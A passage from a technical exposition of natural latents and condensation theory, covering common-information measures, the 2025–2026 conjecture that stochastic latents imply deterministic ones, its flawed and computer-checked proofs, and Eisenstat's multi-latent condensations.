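Wang and colleagues also give a test based on prediction. They merge any values of $X_1$ that give the same distribution for $X_2$, and any values of $X_2$ that give the same distribution for $X_1$. A natural latent exists exactly when one of the merged variables determines the other, and either merged variable then serves as the natural latent.

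If $X_1$ is the past of a process and $X_2$ is its future, merging the values of $X_1$ that give the same distribution over $X_2$ produces the causal states. A process therefore has an exact natural latent between past and future if and only if the future determines the causal state. The even process has one, its causal state, but the golden mean process does not.

If every combination of values has positive probability, the graph has only one component and the common part is constant. A natural latent then exists only if the observables are independent, in which case there is no dependence between them for it to explain.

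### A noisy copy of a bit

Let $X_1$ be a fair bit, and let $X_2$ be a copy of $X_1$ that noise flips with probability 0.1. This pair has the same joint distribution as two successive flips of the sticky coin, so again each bit is a mediator, neither determines the other, and there is no smallest mediator. A natural latent would be the smallest mediator, so the pair has no natural latent.

There are also many mediators in between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Flip $X_1$ with probability $a$ to get a bit $W$, then flip $W$ with probability $b$ to get $X_2$. This gives the right joint distribution whenever

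$$a(1-b)+b(1-a)=0.1,$$

and $W$ is then a mediator. As $a$ increases from 0 to 0.1, $W$ changes gradually from $X_1$ into $X_2$.

Information theorists have two standard measures of what a pair of variables has in common, besides mutual information. Peter Gács and János Körner proposed the entropy of the common part in 1973. This *Gács–Körner common information*, $K$, is the most that either variable alone can reveal with certainty about something both determine. In 1975, Aaron Wyner proposed the least information that a mediator can carry about the pair:

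$$C(X_1;X_2)=\min_{W\text{ a mediator}} I(X_1,X_2;W).$$

Suppose a sender must describe long sequences of $X_1$ to one receiver and $X_2$ to another, over one link shared by both receivers and a private link to each. Karakasis and Saad explain that *Wyner common information*, $C$, is also the lowest rate on the shared link that keeps the total rate at its minimum, $H(X_1,X_2)$.

For the noisy copy, all four combinations can occur, so the common part is constant and $K$ is zero. The mutual information is $1-h(0.1)$, or 0.531 bits, where $h(a)$ is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability $a$. The best mediator for Wyner's measure is the symmetric one, with $a=b\approx0.053$. The formula in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives

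$$C=1+h(0.1)-2h(0.053)\approx0.873\text{ bits}.$$

The mediator $W$ carries less information about the pair than $X_1$, which carries a full bit. But $W$ is not canonical, because it is not a function of $X_1$, or even of both bits together. When both bits are 0, $W$ is probably 0, but it may be 1 if noise flipped both bits. The mediator that carries the fewest bits is therefore not a smallest mediator in the sense needed for translation.

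The three measures always satisfy $K\le I\le C$. Let $V$ be the common part. Since both observables determine $V$, their mutual information splits into

$$I(X_1;X_2)=H(V)+I(X_1;X_2\mid V),$$

and $H(V)$ is $K$, so $K$ cannot exceed $I$. For any mediator $W$, everything $X_1$ reveals about $X_2$ goes through $W$, so $I(X_1;X_2)\le I(X_1;W)\le I(X_1,X_2;W)$, and $I$ cannot exceed $C$.

The equation also shows why the three measures are equal when a natural latent exists. $K$ equals $I$ exactly when $I(X_1;X_2\mid V)$ is zero. $V$ then explains all the dependence between the observables, so it is a mediator and hence a natural latent. It carries $H(V)=I$ bits about the pair, so $C$ is no larger than $I$ and all three are equal. Wang and colleagues note that $C=I$ alone is also enough for a natural latent to exist. Without one, explaining the dependence therefore takes more information than the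 observables share.

| Pair of observables | $K$ | $I$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair bit and a perfect copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair bit and a copy flipped with probability 0.005 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Fair bit and a copy flipped with probability 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Two flips of Alice's coin | 0 | 0.082 | 0.430 |
| Normal variables with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 1.198 | 2.124 |

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* uses the perfect copy to show how fragile exact natural latents are. If a random bit replaces the copy one time in a hundred, which flips it with probability 0.005, the Gács–Körner common information $K$ falls from one bit to zero, while the mutual information falls by less than 5%. Any amount of noise that makes every combination of values possible reduces $K$ to zero, because $K$ depends on which combinations have probability zero and not on how likely the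 others are.

Two flips of Alice's coin differ with probability ⅓, so they have the same joint distribution as a fair bit and a noisy copy of it. The coin's bias is a mediator that carries 0.476 bits about the two flips, while Wyner's mediator carries 0.430 bits, the minimum possible. Another agent modeling only these two flips need not use the bias.

Few other pairs have a known formula for $C$. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) describes $C$ as hard to evaluate for most distributions, because it requires a search over all mediators. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows that $C - I$ is the least total redundancy error an exact mediator can have. This error is the information about the mediator that each observable adds to the other. For the noisy copy, this minimum is 0.342 bits.

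### Coin medians and the temperature of a gas

Because exact natural latents are fragile, Wentworth and Lorell's examples are mostly approximate. They calculate one in full, for a coin whose bias has a uniform prior. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, records the median (whether most flips were heads or tails), and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The bias exactly mediates between them, and the median of the first batch is nearly a redund because the second batch usually has the same median.

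The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, almost all of it from biases near ½. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only for biases between roughly 0.47 and 0.53, which have a total prior probability of 0.06.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias by the mediation error plus twice the larger redundancy error, about 0.12 bits in total. Counting the two redundancy errors separately, as in the entropy proof above, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

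The median is not an approximate natural latent, however, because it is a poor mediator. The two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. The bias accounts for all the mutual information, but neither batch determines the bias exactly. The bias is much closer to being natural for these batches than for two single flips, which reveal too little about it for any good approximation to exist. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend grouping 1,000 die rolls into two halves instead of treating each roll as an observable, because their error bound grows with the number of observables.

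Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The observables are the detailed states of two well-separated regions, each small compared with the container but containing many molecules. Measuring either region gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates nearly always agree closely, so the temperature is approximately a redund. Because molecular motion is chaotic, they expect the detailed states to be nearly independent given the temperature, which makes the temperature approximately a mediator as well.

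The theorem applies to agents with quite different models of the gas. One agent might track every molecule between the two regions over time to explain why the regions are related. If these trajectories are a mediator, they must approximately determine the temperature, even if the agent has no concept of temperature. They must also determine anything coarser that can be inferred from either region alone, such as whether the gas is hotter than 50°C.

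Wentworth and Lorell do not calculate the errors for the gas or prove that the two regions are independent, which they expect on physical grounds. They treat Markov chains the same way. If part of a chain's state almost certainly stays the same over a long period while the rest mixes thoroughly, the conserved part should be an approximate natural latent between the initial and final states.

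## Approximate natural latents and the cost of approximation

A little noise can destroy an exact natural latent, but it often leaves an approximate one. If noise flips the copy of a fair bit with probability 0.005, the original bit still accounts for all the dependence between the two, and someone who sees only the copy has 0.045 bits of uncertainty about the original. Exact natural latents are unique up to relabelling, but approximate ones may not be, depending on how one measures their errors.

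### Two sums of errors

A latent $\Lambda$ over two observables has a mediation error, which is the dependence between the observables that it leaves unexplained, and a redundancy error for each observable. Wentworth and Lorell define redundancy in two ways, which give a stochastic and a deterministic sum of errors:

$$E_{\text{st}}(\Lambda)=I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1),$$

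$$E_{\text{det}}(\Lambda)=I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda\mid X_2).$$

The term $I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)$ is the information that $X_1$ adds about $\Lambda$ for someone who already knows $X_2$. The term $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$ is all the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that such a person has, including any that $X_1$ could not remove. It follows that

$$E_{\text{det}}(\Lambda)=E_{\text{st}}(\Lambda)+2H(\Lambda\mid X_1,X_2).$$

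The two sums therefore differ only because of noise in the latent, meaning uncertainty about the latent that remains when both observables are known. They are equal when the latent is a function of the observables. Attaching an unrelated coin toss to a latent leaves the stochastic sum unchanged and raises the deterministic sum by two bits.

Only the deterministic sum guarantees uniqueness. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that two latents with small deterministic errors nearly determine each other. The entropy inequality for mediators and redunds, applied in both directions and added up, gives

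$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda\mid\Lambda')\le E_{\text{det}}(\Lambda)+E_{\text{det}}(\Lambda').$$

No such bound holds for the stochastic sum. Suppose two agents start from the same exact natural latent and each adds ten fair coin tosses of its own. Both resulting latents have a stochastic sum of zero, but knowing one leaves ten bits of uncertainty about the other.

One could instead ask whether two noisy latents carry the same information about the observables, but that requires a joint distribution over latents from different agents' models. *\$500 + \$500 Bounty Problem* explains that, for this reason, nearly all of Wentworth and Lorell's stochastic theorems had to assume that the agents' latents interact only through the environment. Functions of the observables don't need this assumption, because the distribution of the observables determines their joint distribution. But a theory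 restricted to functions would leave out most of the latents in a Bayesian's world model, unless every good noisy latent can be replaced by a function that is nearly as good.

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work suggested an example in which the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. Suppose the mirror and the skin are nearly independent given the temperature, and either one gives almost all the information about the temperature that both together give. The temperature then has a small stochastic sum, although neither observation reveals the exact temperature. Whether the mirror is foggy is a function that might replace the temperature, but, as another reader noted, only if fog and goose pimples change at about the same temperature.

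The bias of a coin behaves similarly. For two batches of 1,000 flips, the bias has no mediation error, and once one batch is known, the other adds about half a bit of information about the bias. The stochastic sum is therefore about one bit, however long the batches are, because doubling the number of flips adds about half a bit. The deterministic sum is infinite because no finite number of flips determines every digit of the bias. Rounding the bias makes the deterministic sum finite but leaves some dependence between the batches unexplained.

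Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012) had already settled the exact case in a cryptography paper, *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, which studied the same three stochastic errors under the name "tension". They proved that if some latent has all three errors equal to zero, then so does some function that each observable determines. They also proved that when two of the errors must be zero, a noisy latent cannot make the third smaller than a function can. Finally, they showed that the achievable errors change continuously with the joint distribution of the observables, unlike the common part, which can vanish when even slight noise is added. This left open how noisy latents compare with functions when more than one error is positive.

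### The 2025 proof and its flaw

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a latent has small stochastic errors, some latent has deterministic errors at most a few times larger. They hoped for a factor of two or three. In August they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which gives a factor of nine.

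Their proof first replaced $\Lambda$ with a new latent, drawn from the distribution of $\Lambda$ given $X_2$ alone. Once $X_2$ is known, $X_1$ gives no information about the new latent, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. An earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, was supposed to show that the other redundancy error grew by only a bounded factor.

Wentworth and Lorell then considered a latent for which reducing any one error would increase another. They showed that if two values of such a latent can occur with the same value of $X_2$, both give the same distribution for $X_1$. Merging those values does not increase any error. Once all such values are merged, each value of $X_2$ is compatible with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of $X_2$.

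The result about redrawing was false. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake after about 20 hours working through the proof, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The proof scaled down most of the probabilities in two distributions to make the differences between them tiny, then dropped the higher-order terms of an expansion. But those terms depend on the size of a difference relative to the probability itself, so they do not shrink when both probabilities are scaled down by the same factor. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood constructed cases in which redrawing multiplies the error by an arbitrarily large factor. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the step.

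This left the conjecture open, because a good function might exist even where redrawing fails to produce one.

### How much noise can help

Gillen and Harwood then compared noisy latents with functions numerically. Three functions are always available. A constant explains none of the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so its deterministic sum is $I(X_1;X_2)$. A copy of either variable explains all of the dependence, and the sum is $H(X_1\mid X_2)$ for a copy of $X_1$ and $H(X_2\mid X_1)$ for a copy of $X_2$.

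For a fair bit and a noisy copy that differs from it with probability about 0.11, a constant latent and a latent that copies either bit each have a total error of 0.5 bits. No other function of the two bits does better, but a noisy latent can. One such latent repeats the bits' common value 95% of the time when they agree and gives the opposite value the other 5%, and it is a fair coin toss when they disagree. Its mediation error is 0.070 bits and its redundancy errors are about 0.102 bits each. The total is 0.275 bits, so the best function's error is 1.82 times as large.

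That was the largest ratio Gillen and Harwood found for any pair of binary observables. For observables with three values each, their searches reached about 1.79. They also found that noise stops helping once the two bits disagree at least a quarter of the time. Two flips of Alice's coin disagree with probability ⅓, so a constant latent, with an error of 0.082 bits, does as well for those flips as any noisy latent they found.

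They took these results as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture but had no general proof, even for binary observables. They had hoped to show that every noisy latent has an error of at least a fixed fraction of the smallest of $I(X_1;X_2)$, $H(X_1\mid X_2)$ and $H(X_2\mid X_1)$. A reader pointed out that this is false for larger observables. One counterexample is two strings of $2k$ random bits that share their first $k$ bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, with zero error, while the constant and both copies have an error of $k$ bits. A general proof therefore needs functions that keep some parts of the observables and discard others.

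### A proof checked by computer

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of working with AI models in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem says that there is a constant $C$ such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function $\Gamma$ of the observables satisfies

$$E_{\text{det}}(\Gamma)\le C\,E_{\text{st}}(\Lambda)$$

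for every latent $\Lambda$. The constant does not depend on how many values the observables have, and the same function works for every $\Lambda$.

In Lorell's first version of the proof, $C$ was 1771. The AI model Claude Fable soon reduced it to 698, and a later version of the proof reduced it to 96. Another researcher, who had independently written the conjecture in Lean before Lorell announced the result, confirmed that the proof also establishes that formulation.

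A reader found that the constant $C$ must be at least 1.948, which is higher than searches of binary observables had suggested. Lorell's own experiments had pointed to about 1.84. Gillen and Harwood had warned that their search for larger observables often got stuck at only locally optimal latents, which may explain why it missed worse cases. The true value is between 1.948 and 96, and Lorell expects it to be near the bottom of that range, perhaps between two and five.

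A later version holds for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. It was produced mainly with GPT-5.6 and also checked in Lean. It covers latents that each observable must determine alone, latents that need only be recoverable when any single observable is missing, and every requirement in between.

### What a constant of 96 guarantees

Suppose a latent has a stochastic sum of 0.01 bits. The theorem then guarantees a function with a deterministic sum of at most $0.01\,C$:

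| Constant | Guaranteed deterministic sum | Uncertainty left between two such latents, both directions together |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 17.71 bits | 35.42 bits |
| 698 | 6.98 bits | 13.96 bits |
| 96 | 0.96 bits | 1.92 bits |
| 2 (if it could be proved) | 0.02 bits | 0.04 bits |

Whether 0.96 bits is a small error depends on how much information the observables contain. For two images that share thousands of bits, it would be negligible. For two binary observables it is worthless, because a constant or a copy always does better. The errors of the constant and of the copy of $X_1$ add up to

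$$I(X_1;X_2)+H(X_1\mid X_2)=H(X_1),$$

so the smaller of them is at most half the entropy of $X_1$, which is half a bit if $X_1$ is binary. With $C=96$, the theorem improves on this only if the stochastic sum is below about 0.005 bits.

The same difficulty arises with Carol's coin, one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. The bias has a stochastic sum of about one bit for her two batches of flips, so the theorem guarantees a function with a deterministic sum of at most about 96 bits. But the batches share only 3.9 bits of information, so a constant has a sum of 3.9. A bound with a factor of two would guarantee a sum of at most about two bits, which is better than the constant but still far from a latent that both batches determine.

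The theorem also does not identify the function. Lorell would like a constructive proof that shows how to build $\Gamma$ from the distribution, and hopes that a proof with a constant close to the true value will also be simpler. He left the existing argument out of his announcement because it is too ugly to follow in prose. For finite observables, one could in principle try every function, but even two observables with four values each have 16 combinations, which can be grouped in about ten billion ways. The failed 2025 proof did not give a procedure either, since it relied on the existence of an optimal latent without showing how to find it.

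So the theorem is more useful for justifying deterministic latents in further proofs than for finding them in data. Wentworth and Lorell wanted it mainly so that they could restate their results about translation between agents in terms of ordinary functions, which would remove the assumption about how the agents' latents interact.

### Keeping the mediation error fixed

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, so the function may explain less of the dependence than the noisy latent did. The researcher who extended the theorem to more observables would have preferred a stronger version, in which the mediation error does not increase and the redundancy errors grow by a bounded factor. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to the stronger version, and the researcher agreed that this version is false.

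Let $X_1$ be a fair bit, let $X_2$ be a copy of $X_1$ that noise flips with probability $q$, and let $h(q)$ be the entropy of the noise. Let $\Lambda$ be a copy of $X_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and blank otherwise, as decided by an independent coin flip. When $\Lambda$ is blank, all the mutual information between $X_1$ and $X_2$ remains, so the mediation error is $(1-\lambda)\,I(X_1;X_2)$. The redundancy errors sum to $\lambda\,h(q)$.

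A function that explains at least as much of the dependence cannot be constant, so it must distinguish some of the four combinations of bits. If the combinations are arranged as the corners of a square, with neighbouring corners differing in one bit, the function must change its value along at least two sides. Each change adds $h(q)/2$ to the redundancy errors, so the total is at least $h(q)$, which is $1/\lambda$ times the error of the noisy latent. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the function's error is at least a hundred times larger, and the ratio has no upper limit as $\lambda$ shrinks.

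Noisy latents have this advantage because a biased coin flip can choose between two latents with any probability. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran proved that the combinations of errors that noisy latents can achieve form a convex region, so every combination between two achievable ones is also achievable. Functions of finite observables achieve only a finite number of combinations. If the mediation error must not exceed a set limit, a noisy latent can meet that limit exactly, while the nearest permitted function may be far from it.

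The example is consistent with the theorem about sums. The stochastic sum of $\Lambda$ is a weighted average of $I(X_1;X_2)$ (the error of a constant) and $h(q)$ (the error of a copy). An average cannot be smaller than both, so one of these functions is at least as good as $\Lambda$.

A small relaxation, allowing the function up to twice the mediation error of $\Lambda$, also removes the problem in this example. The constant is then allowed whenever $\lambda$ is at most ½, and for larger $\lambda$ a copy has at most twice the redundancy error of $\Lambda$. It is unknown whether some relaxed version holds for all observables.

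### Is there a largest approximate redund?

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent, even approximately, but they could still have a largest approximate redund, which contains nearly all the information about the observables that any other approximate redund contains. In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered another $500 for a proof that a largest approximate redund always exists. Such a proof, with good error bounds, would also have settled their first conjecture.

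In the exact case, the common part of the observables, $\Omega$, is the largest redund even if noisy redunds are allowed. If the stochastic redundancy errors of $\Gamma$ are zero, the distribution of $\Gamma$ given $x_1$ equals its distribution given $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ can occur together. This distribution is therefore the same throughout each connected component of the graph that defines $\Omega$. Hence $\Gamma$ is independent of the observables given $\Omega$, so $\Omega$ contains all the information about them that $\Gamma$ does.

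*Maximum redund=Maximal redund* gives another argument for why a largest redund exists for functions without error. If each observable determines two latents, it also determines the pair, so any two redunds can be combined into another. A redund with the greatest possible entropy must contain every other one, since adding anything new would raise its entropy. This reasoning fails for approximate redunds because their errors can add up. Combining a hundred redunds that each have a small error may produce a latent with an error a hundred times larger.

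Thane Ruthenis proposed a counterexample based on this weakness. Let $X_1$ be a string of $n$ fair bits and $X_2$ a copy in which noise flips each bit independently with probability $p$. A copy of any one bit of $X_1$ is an approximate redund with error $h(p)$, since that much uncertainty about the bit remains given $X_2$. There are $n$ such redunds, all independent. A largest redund would have to contain most of the information in each of them. If it copied them all, its error would be $n\,h(p)$, which exceeds any fixed multiple of $h(p)$ once $n$ is large enough.

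Ruthenis thought it was clearly impossible for any latent to capture what the two strings share while including hardly any of the information that belongs to only one of them, but did not prove this step.

Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, writing for a different purpose, show as part of their argument that for any latent over $n$ independent copies of a pair, there is a latent over a single pair with at most $1/n$ of each of the three errors. So if $\Omega$ is a redund for the long strings with errors of at most $C\,h(p)$, some latent for a single pair of bits has redundancy errors of at most $C\,h(p)/n$, which tend to zero as $n$ grows.

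Their results on the region of achievable errors then imply that the mediation error of this latent cannot stay below that of the best exact redund. For a noisy bit, the only exact redund is a constant, which leaves all $1-h(p)$ bits of dependence unexplained. The redund $\Omega$ must therefore leave nearly $n\,(1-h(p))$ bits of dependence between the strings. Unexplained dependence cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about $X_1$, so $\Omega$ leaves almost $1-h(p)$ bits of uncertainty about at least one bit of $X_1$.

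A largest redund may leave at most $C\,h(p)$ bits of uncertainty. For $p=0.01$, the uncertainty is about 0.92 bits and the limit is about $0.08\,C$ bits, so $C$ cannot be 2 or 3. A small enough $p$ rules out any other constant in the same way. A largest approximate redund, in the sense of the bounty, therefore does not always exist.

This is compatible with Lorell's theorem. The smallest stochastic sum for the two strings is $n$ times the smallest sum for a single noisy pair. Long strings therefore have no good natural latent for a function to approximate.

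Ruthenis suggested two ways to change the question. The first is to consider only observables with a suitable structure, such as those generated by a sparse hierarchy of variables, in the hope that the physical world mostly has this form. The second is to judge a redund by the fraction of its information that is shared rather than by the number of unshared bits. A copy of all $n$ bits is then as good a redund as a copy of one bit, because the shared fraction is $1-h(p)$ in both cases. Nobody has shown that a largest redund always exists under either proposal.

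## Condensation: splitting a model into several canonical latents

A single natural latent cannot describe a set of observables when different pairs of them share different information. For example, let $U$, $V$ and $T$ be independent fair bits, and let the observables be $(U,V)$, $(V,T)$ and $(T,U)$. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) would instead use three latents, attaching $V$ to the first two observables, $T$ to the last two, and $U$ to the first and third. Under conditions that these observables meet, any two such assignments of latents must largely agree.

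### One latent for each set of observables

In Eisenstat's setting, a model of $X_1,\dots,X_n$ has a latent $Y_S$ for every nonempty set $S$ of observables, although most are usually constant. Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) calls $S$ the latent's scope. The latents whose scope contains $X_i$ must together determine $X_i$.

Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any question a visitor asks. A notebook on differential equations would carry the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so the notebooks on those subjects don't have to repeat its contents. The aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches, with no penalty for storage or for any computation the clerk does with the notebooks.

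In the probabilistic version, a question is a set $A$ of observables. Its cost is the *conditioned score*,

$$\chi(A)=\sum_{S\cap A\neq\emptyset}H\big(Y_S\mid Y_T\text{ for all }T\supsetneq S\big).$$

The sum covers every latent whose scope overlaps $A$. Each latent contributes only the information it adds to the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own, because the clerk always fetches those too. The fetched latents determine the observables in $A$, so $\chi(A)$ is at least the entropy $H(X_A)$. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every $A$.

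### Three words on one topic

In Kirchner's example, a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal probability. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table shows how many bits each of four questions requires under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
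|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (the lower bound) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic attached to all three words, each choice to its own word | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| No topic, each whole word by itself | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic attached to words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| All four bits in one latent for all three words | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the first arrangement is perfect. Leaving out the topic latent means repeating the topic in every word's latent. If the topic latent's scope omits word 1, the latent for word 1 has to include the topic, and answering any question that combines word 1 with another word means fetching the topic twice. The single latent in the last row is as compact as possible for the whole data set, but answering a question about one word requires fetching two irrelevant bits. The score covers every question because ordinary compression doesn't penalise this last arrangement.

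### When a perfect condensation exists

Let $F_A$ be the collection of latents fetched for $A$. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits the excess cost into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$\chi(A)-H(X_A)=\Big[\chi(A)-H(F_A)\Big]+H(F_A\mid X_A).$$

The bracket measures how much latents depend on each other beyond what the latents above them explain. The last term is the remaining uncertainty about the fetched latents once the observables in $A$ are known.

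Both parts must be zero in a perfect condensation. By Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10, a condensation is perfect if and only if it meets two conditions. First, each observable must by itself determine every latent whose scope contains it, as any one word reveals the topic. Second, given the latents above it, each latent must be independent of all the others except those with smaller scopes inside its own.

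For two observables, a perfect condensation exists exactly when a natural latent does. A fair bit and a noisy copy of it have no natural latent, so they have no perfect condensation. With three observables, a perfect condensation can fail to exist for another reason. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, and let $X_3$ record whether they differ. Any two of these bits are independent, so a latent that both determine must be constant. That leaves only the latents for single observables. In a perfect condensation these would be independent, which would make the three bits independent, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ together determine $X_3$.

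Even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible here. The first of two totals is the number of bits used to answer four questions, one about each observable alone and one about all three together. The second is the number used to answer the three questions about pairs. A latent with one observable in its scope is counted twice in both totals, a latent with two is counted three times in both, and a latent with all three is counted four times in the first and three times in the second. The first total is therefore at least as large as the second, which is at least 6 bits. But the entropies for the first four questions add up to only 5 bits, so answering at least one of them takes at least a quarter of a bit more than its entropy. Demski attributes such failures to negative interaction information, the difference between these sums of entropies, which here is $5-6=-1$ bit.

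### What two perfect condensations share

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. By Theorem 5.15, for any set $S$, Alice's latent for $S$ and all her latents above it together determine Bob's corresponding collection, and vice versa.

This follows from the theorem that every mediator determines every redund. When $S=\{X_1,X_2\}$, the latents at or above $S$ are those whose scope contains both observables. Either observable determines Alice's latents at or above $S$, so they form a redund. Given Bob's latents at or above $S$, his remaining latents for $X_1$ are independent of his remaining latents for $X_2$, so his latents at or above $S$ form a mediator and determine Alice's. A larger $S$ requires repeating the argument once for each additional observable.

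The theorem does not determine each latent on its own. In the three-word example, Alice might record each word choice as one bit, with 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw". Bob might use 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Both arrangements are perfect, but Alice's bit for the first word is independent of Bob's. Once the topic is known, each bit determines the word and hence the other bit. Alice and Bob agree about the topic, because no latent lies above it, and about the topic and word choice taken together.

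### Imperfect scores and leaking information

In real data, one observation rarely determines everything above it. For example, a single point from a cluster only roughly indicates the cluster's centre. Suppose each of the three words comes from the wrong topic with probability 0.05. One word then leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the topic, two words leave 0.12 on average, and all three leave 0.04. If Alice attaches the topic to all three words and each whole word to itself, her excess bits are exactly these amounts.

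Eisenstat's Theorem 6.8 bounds the disagreement in such cases. Let $W$ be one or more of Alice's latents, and choose sets of observables $A_1,\dots,A_k$. Let $C_j$ be the collection of Bob's latents whose scopes overlap every one of $A_1,\dots,A_j$. Then

$$H(W\mid C_k)\le\sum_{j=1}^kH(W\mid X_{A_j})+\sum_{j=2}^kI\big(C_{j-1};F_{A_j}\mid C_j\big),$$

where $F_{A_j}$ now refers to the latents Bob fetches for $A_j$. The first sum measures how well each set of observables determines Alice's latents. The second measures how far Bob's latents depart from the independence that a perfect condensation requires. Every term on the right involves only one agent's model, so the bound holds for any joint distribution that is consistent with both models.

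Let $W$ be Alice's topic, and suppose Bob's independence is exact. If the chosen sets are the three single words, $C_3$ contains only Bob's latent for all three words, and the bound is 0.86 bits, which guarantees almost nothing about a one-bit topic. If the sets are the three pairs of words, $C_3$ contains all Bob's latents for two or more words, and the bound falls to 0.36 bits. If the whole text is the only set, the bound is 0.04 bits, but it then applies to all of Bob's latents together. The guarantee that Bob's latents contain Alice's topic gets stronger as the topic is allowed to spread over more of them.

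### From condensations to natural latents and back

Suppose answering any question takes at most $\varepsilon$ bits more than the question's entropy. Then for any group of observables, the bundle of all latents whose scopes include at least two members of the group has a mediation error of at most $\varepsilon$. Knowing all but one of the group's members also determines the bundle to within $\varepsilon$ bits, because every latent in it still has at least one of the remaining members in its scope.

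For a group of two, the bundle is therefore an approximate natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. For larger groups, it may satisfy only the weaker form of redundancy, as with the three pairs of bits, where it takes two observables to determine the bundle.

Keeping only the latents whose scopes contain the whole group gives a latent that each member determines, with each redundancy error at most $\varepsilon$. If the discarded part of the bundle adds at most $\delta$ bits to what remains, the mediation error for a group of $k$ observables is at most $\varepsilon+k\delta$. The group therefore has an ordinary natural latent when it has little structure below the level of the whole group.

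In the other direction, let $\Lambda$ be a natural latent whose mediation error and individual redundancy errors are each at most $\varepsilon$. Attach $\Lambda$ to all the observables and each observable to itself. The cost of a question is then

$$H(\Lambda)+\sum_{i\in A}H(X_i\mid\Lambda)\le H(\Lambda,X_A)+\varepsilon\le H(X_A)+2\varepsilon,$$

so the error at most doubles. The uniqueness of exact natural latents is the case of Theorem 5.15 in which $S$ contains every observable and nothing lies above it.

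### Eisenstat's degrees of agreement

Requiring low scores for every question is demanding. For example, attaching a coin's unknown bias to all its flips makes a question about one flip score far higher than the flip's entropy. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes a looser condition called almost perfect condensation. It still limits the number of latents and requires approximate independence, but for a fixed number $m$, it requires only that more than $m$ observables from a latent's scope nearly determine that latent and those above it.

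Eisenstat's example uses dice drawn from a bag of dice with different biases. Each observation is the total of two dice, and the latents are the biases. Suppose there are ten dice from a finite number of kinds, and someone throws each possible pair a hundred times. Each die then affects 900 totals and shares only 100 of them with any other die. An observer learns little about either die from a single total, but can infer the biases from a large and varied set of totals.

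How closely two such models agree depends on whether their latents are well separated, meaning that for any two scopes, at least one has more than $m$ members outside the other. Eisenstat describes three cases, without giving proofs:

- If both models are well separated, their latents match one to one, and each nearly determines its partner.
- If only one is, the latents of the other fall into groups, and each group matches one latent of the well-separated model.
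- If neither is, a small set of latents in one model still determines each latent in the other.

A one-to-one match presumably also requires every latent to carry some information, since a model can attach a constant to any set.

A random walk illustrates the weakest kind of agreement. At each step the walker moves one unit up or down with equal probability. We can attach the position near the middle of the walk to the whole walk, then the position near the middle of each half to that half, and so on. Given a position, the steps before it are independent of the steps after it, so the independence condition holds exactly, wherever the cuts fall. But if Alice first cuts a 1,000-step walk at step 500 and Bob cuts it at step 510, Bob's position typically differs from Alice's by about three units. To determine her position with reasonable confidence, he also needs the positions at a few of his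 finer cuts. Eisenstat asks whether this few-to-one relation is the best possible, and whether it extends to models of magnets near a phase transition, which have structure at every scale.

Eisenstat also wants less artificial examples and a definition with fewer arbitrary choices. For instance, the number $m$ is a poor measure of information in an image, because many neighbouring points give less information about a shape than the same number of scattered ones. The requirements on $m$ also conflict. A latent for a tree and another for one of its branches count as separate only if $m$ is small compared with the number of points outside the branch or the tree, but $m$ must be large enough that the observations that determine the tree cover its overall shape. Replacing the count with a rule about how well the observations cover a region could help, but that rule would also need to be justified.

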